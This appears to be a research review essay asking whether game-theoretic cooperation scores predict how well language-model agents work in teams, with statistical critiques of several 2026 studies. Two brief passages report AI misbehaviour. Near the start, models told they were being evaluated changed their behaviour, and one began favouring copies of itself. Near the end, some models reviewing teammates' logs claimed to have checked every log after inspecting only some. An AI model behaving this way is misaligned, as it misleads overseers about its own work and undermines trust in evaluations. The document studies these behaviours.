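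These are clear differences in disposition between models, and Fable's disposition was stable across most partners. However, some instructions changed the models' dispositions. When the models were told in the prompt that the simulation was an evaluation, that it would run many times and that success was measured by average credits, Sol and GLM gave up much less for others, and Fable started to favour copies of itself over other models.

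## Do game scores predict collaborative work?

Teams of language-model agents now write software, analyse data and check each other's work. Testing every model in such a team is slow and expensive, so developers would benefit from a short set of games that predicted which models make good teammates. But accurate predictions alone would not prove that the games measure a cooperative ability. Game scores may only repeat what solo tests already measure, so they would have to improve on predictions made from solo scores.

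### The general factor in language models

Language models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor behind this is mostly a proxy for model size. People have no comparable design parameter, so such a factor may only reflect an engineering choice in language models, even if it would point to an ability in people.

Recent models show the same tendency, although its strength depends on the benchmark. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, lists scores for 41 open-weight models. Scores on a broad knowledge test correlate at 0.87 with scores on graduate-level science questions, but only at 0.56 with scores in either mathematics or precise instruction following. Mathematics and instruction-following scores correlate at 0.32.

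Capability helps in cooperative games too. In Chirra and colleagues' coordination games, for example, weaker models wrote programs that scored lower both when paired with copies of themselves and when paired with each other.

Capability matters less when nothing in the task tells agents to coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could coordinate by leaving notes in a shared store but weren't told to. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its runs, and the far smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in all 40 runs, while the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50, though the two had different reasoning settings. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store at all. This looks more like a difference in habit than in skill, so a model that is able to coordinate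 may still not do so unless asked.

### Six games and a science project

Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether games predict collaborative work. They had each of the 41 models play six games, normally with ten players in two groups of five, and recorded one average per game.

| Game | What the average measures | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10; all earn twice the lowest effort, minus their own | 10 |
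| Commons | Units taken from a shared pool; the rest triples and all share it | 0 |
| Commons with fines | As above, but players can pay to fine members of their own group | 0 |
| Collective risk | Contributions per round; if the total is too low, all may lose their savings | About 1 |
| O-Ring | Units taken from a shared pool in order to work; both groups must produce enough | 6 |
| Public goods | Tokens given to the group's pool, which doubles | 10 |

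The same models then carried out 17,388 simulated science projects. In each, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write a report on a shared budget. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

Kumar and colleagues predicted these grades from the six game averages, controlling for model size, whether the model reasons at length before answering, and benchmark scores in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They concluded that cooperative disposition is a measurable property distinct from general ability. The table shows how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a model's game average is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same. The 95% interval excludes zero for every number except 0.043.

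| Game average | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, effort | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Commons, units taken | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| Commons with fines, units taken | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
| Collective risk, contribution | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring, units taken | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods, contribution | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |

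If agents have a broad cooperative disposition, the numbers should be positive for effort and contributions and negative for taking from the commons. Only 6 of the 15 numbers outside the O-Ring row have the expected sign, about what chance would produce. O-Ring is the only game whose numbers have the same sign for all three grades.

Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret as cooperation. In this game, each group's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, times the product of its five members' units, each divided by 10. Both groups need an output of at least 50. If all ten players take 5 units, each group produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵, or 23, and everyone loses what they spent. If all take 6, each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or 54, and everyone gets the reward. Taking fewer units is better for the group only down to 6, and below that the project fails. Players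 invest in this game by taking units, and the models that took more produced worse reports, whereas according to the abstract, models that invest in team production produce better ones. The result fits a cooperative disposition only if most models took more than 6 units.

The two commons games are a clearer warning. They have the same pool and choices, apart from the fines, yet their coefficients for quality are large and have opposite signs. This often happens when a regression contains two nearly identical predictors, because the coefficients depend on small differences between them. A model one standard deviation above average in both games has a predicted quality 0.13 above average (0.651 − 0.520). If it is instead 1.2 standard deviations above average in the first and 0.8 in the second, its predicted quality is 0.37 above average. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as sensitivity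 to punishment. That is possible, but they would have to confirm it with new models.

Some small models also chose very high numbers whatever the game. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the smallest Gemma 3 took 9.5 to 10 units from the commons, made an effort of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round against the collective risk, where about 1 is enough. Such a model looks selfish in the first game, fully cooperative in the second and far more generous than necessary in the third, but it may only be picking high numbers. Questionnaire designers address the same problem by reversing some of the questions. A researcher could ask half of the models how many units to leave in the pool instead of how many to take. Several of the printed prompts also give the wrong number of players, which may have confused models that tried to calculate their best move.

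These results are less precise than reported. The analysis has 3,473 cases, each a model under one set of project conditions, but a model's game averages are the same in all of its cases. There are therefore only 41 different sets of averages, one per model, and 11 of the predictors vary only between models. The printed equation for the grades has no term for lasting differences between models that the predictors miss, and the full table in the appendix lists none. Without one, the analysis treats about 85 cases per model as independent evidence.

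If such differences make up a fifth of the unexplained variance, the margins of error should be about √(1 + 84 × 0.2), or 4.2, times as wide. The O-Ring effects on quality (−0.16 ± 0.06) and completeness (−0.23 ± 0.09) would still be distinguishable from zero, but the effect on accuracy would be borderline and the weakest-link effect on accuracy would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The sample is also uneven, since the six models with the best knowledge scores together supply 99 of the 3,473 cases, fewer than some weak models supply individually.

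The main analysis also estimates the models' game dispositions together with the effects of those dispositions on the reports, so the report grades can influence the estimated dispositions. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the dispositions from the games alone, the two commons effects on quality shrank, one from 0.65 to 0.42 and the other from −0.52 to −0.26, but most effects in the table kept their sign.

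Another experiment in the same paper is more informative about cause and effect, because it changed how cooperatively the models played. Asking models to consider what other players think brought their choices in the games closer to the best outcome for everyone. The same kind of prompt made no clear difference to the accuracy or quality of the reports, and raised completeness by only 0.02.

The study also didn't test a single agent doing the whole project with the same budget. The three benchmarks are a poor substitute for that test, since a model can be good at mathematics and bad at writing reports, whether it works alone or with other agents. The study provides some evidence that behaviour in games contains information that benchmarks miss, but little evidence that this information reflects a cooperative disposition.

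### One coding agent or two

*CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, includes the missing solo condition. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to existing software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. In the solo condition, one agent writes both. In the pair condition, two copies of the model write one feature each in separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's work. A program then merges the two versions, and the pair succeeds if the result passes the tests for both features.

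| Model | One agent | Two agents | Two agents as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

Over all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents, even though each member of a pair could take as many actions as the single agent. Working together clearly added difficulties, but it is less clear whether the models differ in their ability to overcome them. Success rates alone and in pairs correlate at about 0.95, so the best programmers also formed the best pairs. The models rank differently in the last column, which gives successes in pairs as a share of successes alone. MiniMax-M2 lost far more than the weaker Qwen3-Coder, which Khatua and colleagues take as a sign that coding ability does not predict coordination.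 Five models are thin evidence for this, and the 73% for the weakest model is based on 30 successes in pairs and 41 alone.

Being able to talk hardly helped the pairs. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks both with and without messages, and no other model's rate changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines, but the agents often failed to agree on what the code should do, so two versions could merge cleanly and still not work. A pair's score mostly reflects how often two pieces of code, written more or less independently, happen to fit together. The results therefore show that the models were bad at coordinating, but the scores are a poor way to rank them on that ability.

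Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken or uncheckable commitments and 26% to poor communication. These causes correspond to three of the four requirements of cooperation that Dafoe and colleagues list. The same agents could fail at any of the three, so the breakdown does not show whether they are separate abilities.

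The *CooperBench* version presented in October 2026 adds two comparisons that make coding difficulty an unlikely explanation for the agents' failures. Pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. When each agent was able to write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time.

Newer systems have narrowed the gap. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents propose rules after problems in their joint work, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code, and built the adopted rules into the software that runs the team. On 47 *CooperBench* tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a pair using this system solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. That difference could easily be chance, but the pair did not show the usual large loss from working together. On the full benchmark, excluding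 183 tasks that Du and colleagues judged broken, the system solved 371 of 469 tasks, or 79%. The broken tasks may make the success rates in the table above too low, but they should affect the comparison between one agent and two less, because both faced the same tasks.

Teams can even do better than a single agent on longer projects, though they use more tokens. In a separate experiment with three models and ten software projects, Du and colleagues measured the share of groups of related requirements that the finished program met in full. A single agent met 8%, a team of eight met 16%, and a team with the rule system met 20%. The single agent used an average of 3.4 million tokens per project, the ordinary team 45 million, and the team with rules 7.3 million. Since the teams used more computation, their lead does not prove that cooperation helped. But the same models did much better or worse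 in teams depending on how the work was organised, so a pair's score on *CooperBench* reflects the model's tools and rules as well as the model.

### Scoring individual teammates

A team's score does not reveal which member was responsible for it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tried to measure single models by placing each in a small team whose other members stayed the same. One teammate follows a script with several branches and creates a problem, while the others are language models. There are 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions:

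- resisting pressure to do something unsafe;
- reporting misconduct;
- sharing information and asking for it;
- bringing an upset colleague back into the work;
- keeping the team on track;
- handling conflict in a negotiation;
- taking initiative when nobody has been given a job that needs doing;
- checking and repairing work taken over from a weaker model.

In one initiative task, the model places orders for a purchasing team and reads that a supplier will raise its prices on Monday. A colleague on leave has a large order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it before the increase, while Claude Opus 5.5 handled only its own orders. In a hospital task, Opus corrected a dangerous mistake in a colleague's surgery list, but Astra never opened the list. Both models could do both tasks alone.

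Each model attempts every task in three versions: alone with all the information, in a team with a well-behaved teammate, and in a team with the problem. Only tasks that the model solves alone count towards its score. The table shows results for 5 of the 19 models. The capability index combines public tests of coding, science, general knowledge and tool use. The last column gives the share of possible joint points achieved in the model's negotiations.

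| Model | Capability index | Overall | Initiative | Sharing | Conflict score | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 76.6 | 73 | 94 | 30 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 76.5 | 87 | 91 | 16 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 54 | 74 | 9 | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 46.5 | 55.6 | 23 | 24 | 45 | 90% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 22.9 | 30.6 | 0 | 18 | 53 | 67% |

One component accounts for 71% of the variance in the eight dimensions. Seven of them correlate with one another at 0.59 or more, but the eighth, conflict, correlates negatively with all the others. The negative correlations come largely from the scoring rule. A model gets 1 point for reaching the best joint deal and meeting the task's other requirements, half a point for standing firm without full success, and nothing for giving in. Nemotron has the highest conflict score of the 18 models compared, mostly because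 it often stands firm, but it achieves the smallest share of the joint points. Models that gave in still obtained 93% of the possible joint points when they reached a valid agreement. If cooperative ability means achieving joint gains, the joint points are the better measure, and they correlate with the capability index at 0.52, compared with −0.34 for the conflict score.

General capability predicts most of the variation in overall scores. Across the 17 models with a published capability index, the index and the overall score have a correlation of 0.92, which leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. The correlation is still about 0.89 without the two weakest models. Counting only tasks that a model can solve alone does not remove the influence of capability, because a model that barely solves a task alone may fail when it also has to follow a conversation, while a stronger model is more likely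 to manage both.

Some of the remainder seems real. Wu and colleagues found that scores on two halves of the test agree almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.98), so chance explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Argon and Fable have nearly the same capability index, but their overall scores differ by 11 points. When Chirra and colleagues had Fable and Astra write programs for cooperative games, the two did about equally well, yet Fable also trails Astra by 11 points as a teammate. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but this pair is weak evidence against using game scores to choose a teammate.

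The published scores allow a rough check of whether any general factor remains after accounting for capability. We exclude the two weakest models, which score near zero in several dimensions, as well as conflict and the two safety dimensions, in which most models score close to 100%. The other five dimensions have an average pairwise correlation of 0.73. With the capability index held constant, the average falls to 0.36, and the ten correlations range from 0.01 to 0.66.

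A general cooperative ability would produce correlations like these, but so would an imperfect measure of capability. If the index had a reliability of 0.85 as a measure of the models' solo skill in this experiment, correcting for the error would reduce the average correlation to about zero. That reliability is plausible because the index rates each model at its highest reasoning setting, while Wu and colleagues ran nearly all of these models at the lightest one. All eight dimensions also share a format (scripted teammates, the same partner models and several rounds of conversation), which could raise the correlations. The 0.36 is still the best available hint of a general cooperative ability separate from solo skill, though it comes from only 15 models, several from the same developers.

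*CoCoBench* (2026) scores agents in simulated physical tasks on how well they divide the work, do steps in the right order, avoid using the same object at once and hand things over. The four scores were largely unrelated across 897 attempts by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper presents this as evidence of four distinct abilities rather than one general one. The correlations show that an attempt with good handovers need not have a good division of labour, but finding out whether models that are good at handovers are also good at dividing work requires scores from many models.

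A perfect score in a small team was a poor guide to how a model would behave in a large one, even though the task was much the same. Five leading models, Argon, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, all reported misconduct in 100% of the ordinary small-team tests. Wu and colleagues then had them review the work of up to 16 teammates, one of whom had deleted incriminating entries from a log. With 16 teammates, Opus and Fable checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made claims about all the logs in 74% of runs. Argon did so in 6%, while Astra and Sol checked every log.

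### What a decisive study would need

A study that settles whether games predict collaborative work would have to combine the strengths of these experiments. It needs games that are unlike the work, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, a solo version of every project, as in *CooperBench*, and scores for individual agents, as in Wu and colleagues' tests. Agents should also work with several unfamiliar partners. The analysis could then use an equation such as

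Y_ijk = α + β · game_i + γ · solo_i + partner_j + project_k + u_i + ε_ijk

where Y_ijk is the joint result when agent *i* works with partner *j* on project *k*. The coefficient γ captures how much solo skill on the same kind of project contributes, and β shows what the games add. The term u_i stands for lasting differences between agents that neither score captures. Without it, thousands of projects by a few dozen models would again look like thousands of independent cases.

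The solo condition should have the same tools and total computation as the team, and enough repetitions to make its scores highly reliable. Before seeing the results, researchers should decide which behaviour counts as cooperative in each game. They should also reverse the numbers in half of the prompts, use at least two wordings per game, and score common-interest and mixed-motive games separately.

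Finding enough independent models is the hardest requirement to meet. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes roughly 85 independent agents, about the same as the number of groups the c factor studies needed, but the 41 models in Kumar and colleagues' study come from only 12 families. With 12 independent cases, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.57. Predicting the results of model families left out of the analysis would at least show whether the games add anything useful, but comparisons between existing models may not be able to give a convincing answer for now.

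Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the differences themselves. They could take 20 models, train one copy of each on cooperative games and another on solo games with the same format and amount of practice, and then give both copies the same projects and partners. If the copies trained on cooperative games did better in joint projects but no better alone, they would have learned something about cooperation that carries over to work. If they improved only in projects that resembled the training games, such as negotiations after bargaining games, it would make more sense to test each cooperative skill separately than to look for one overall score.
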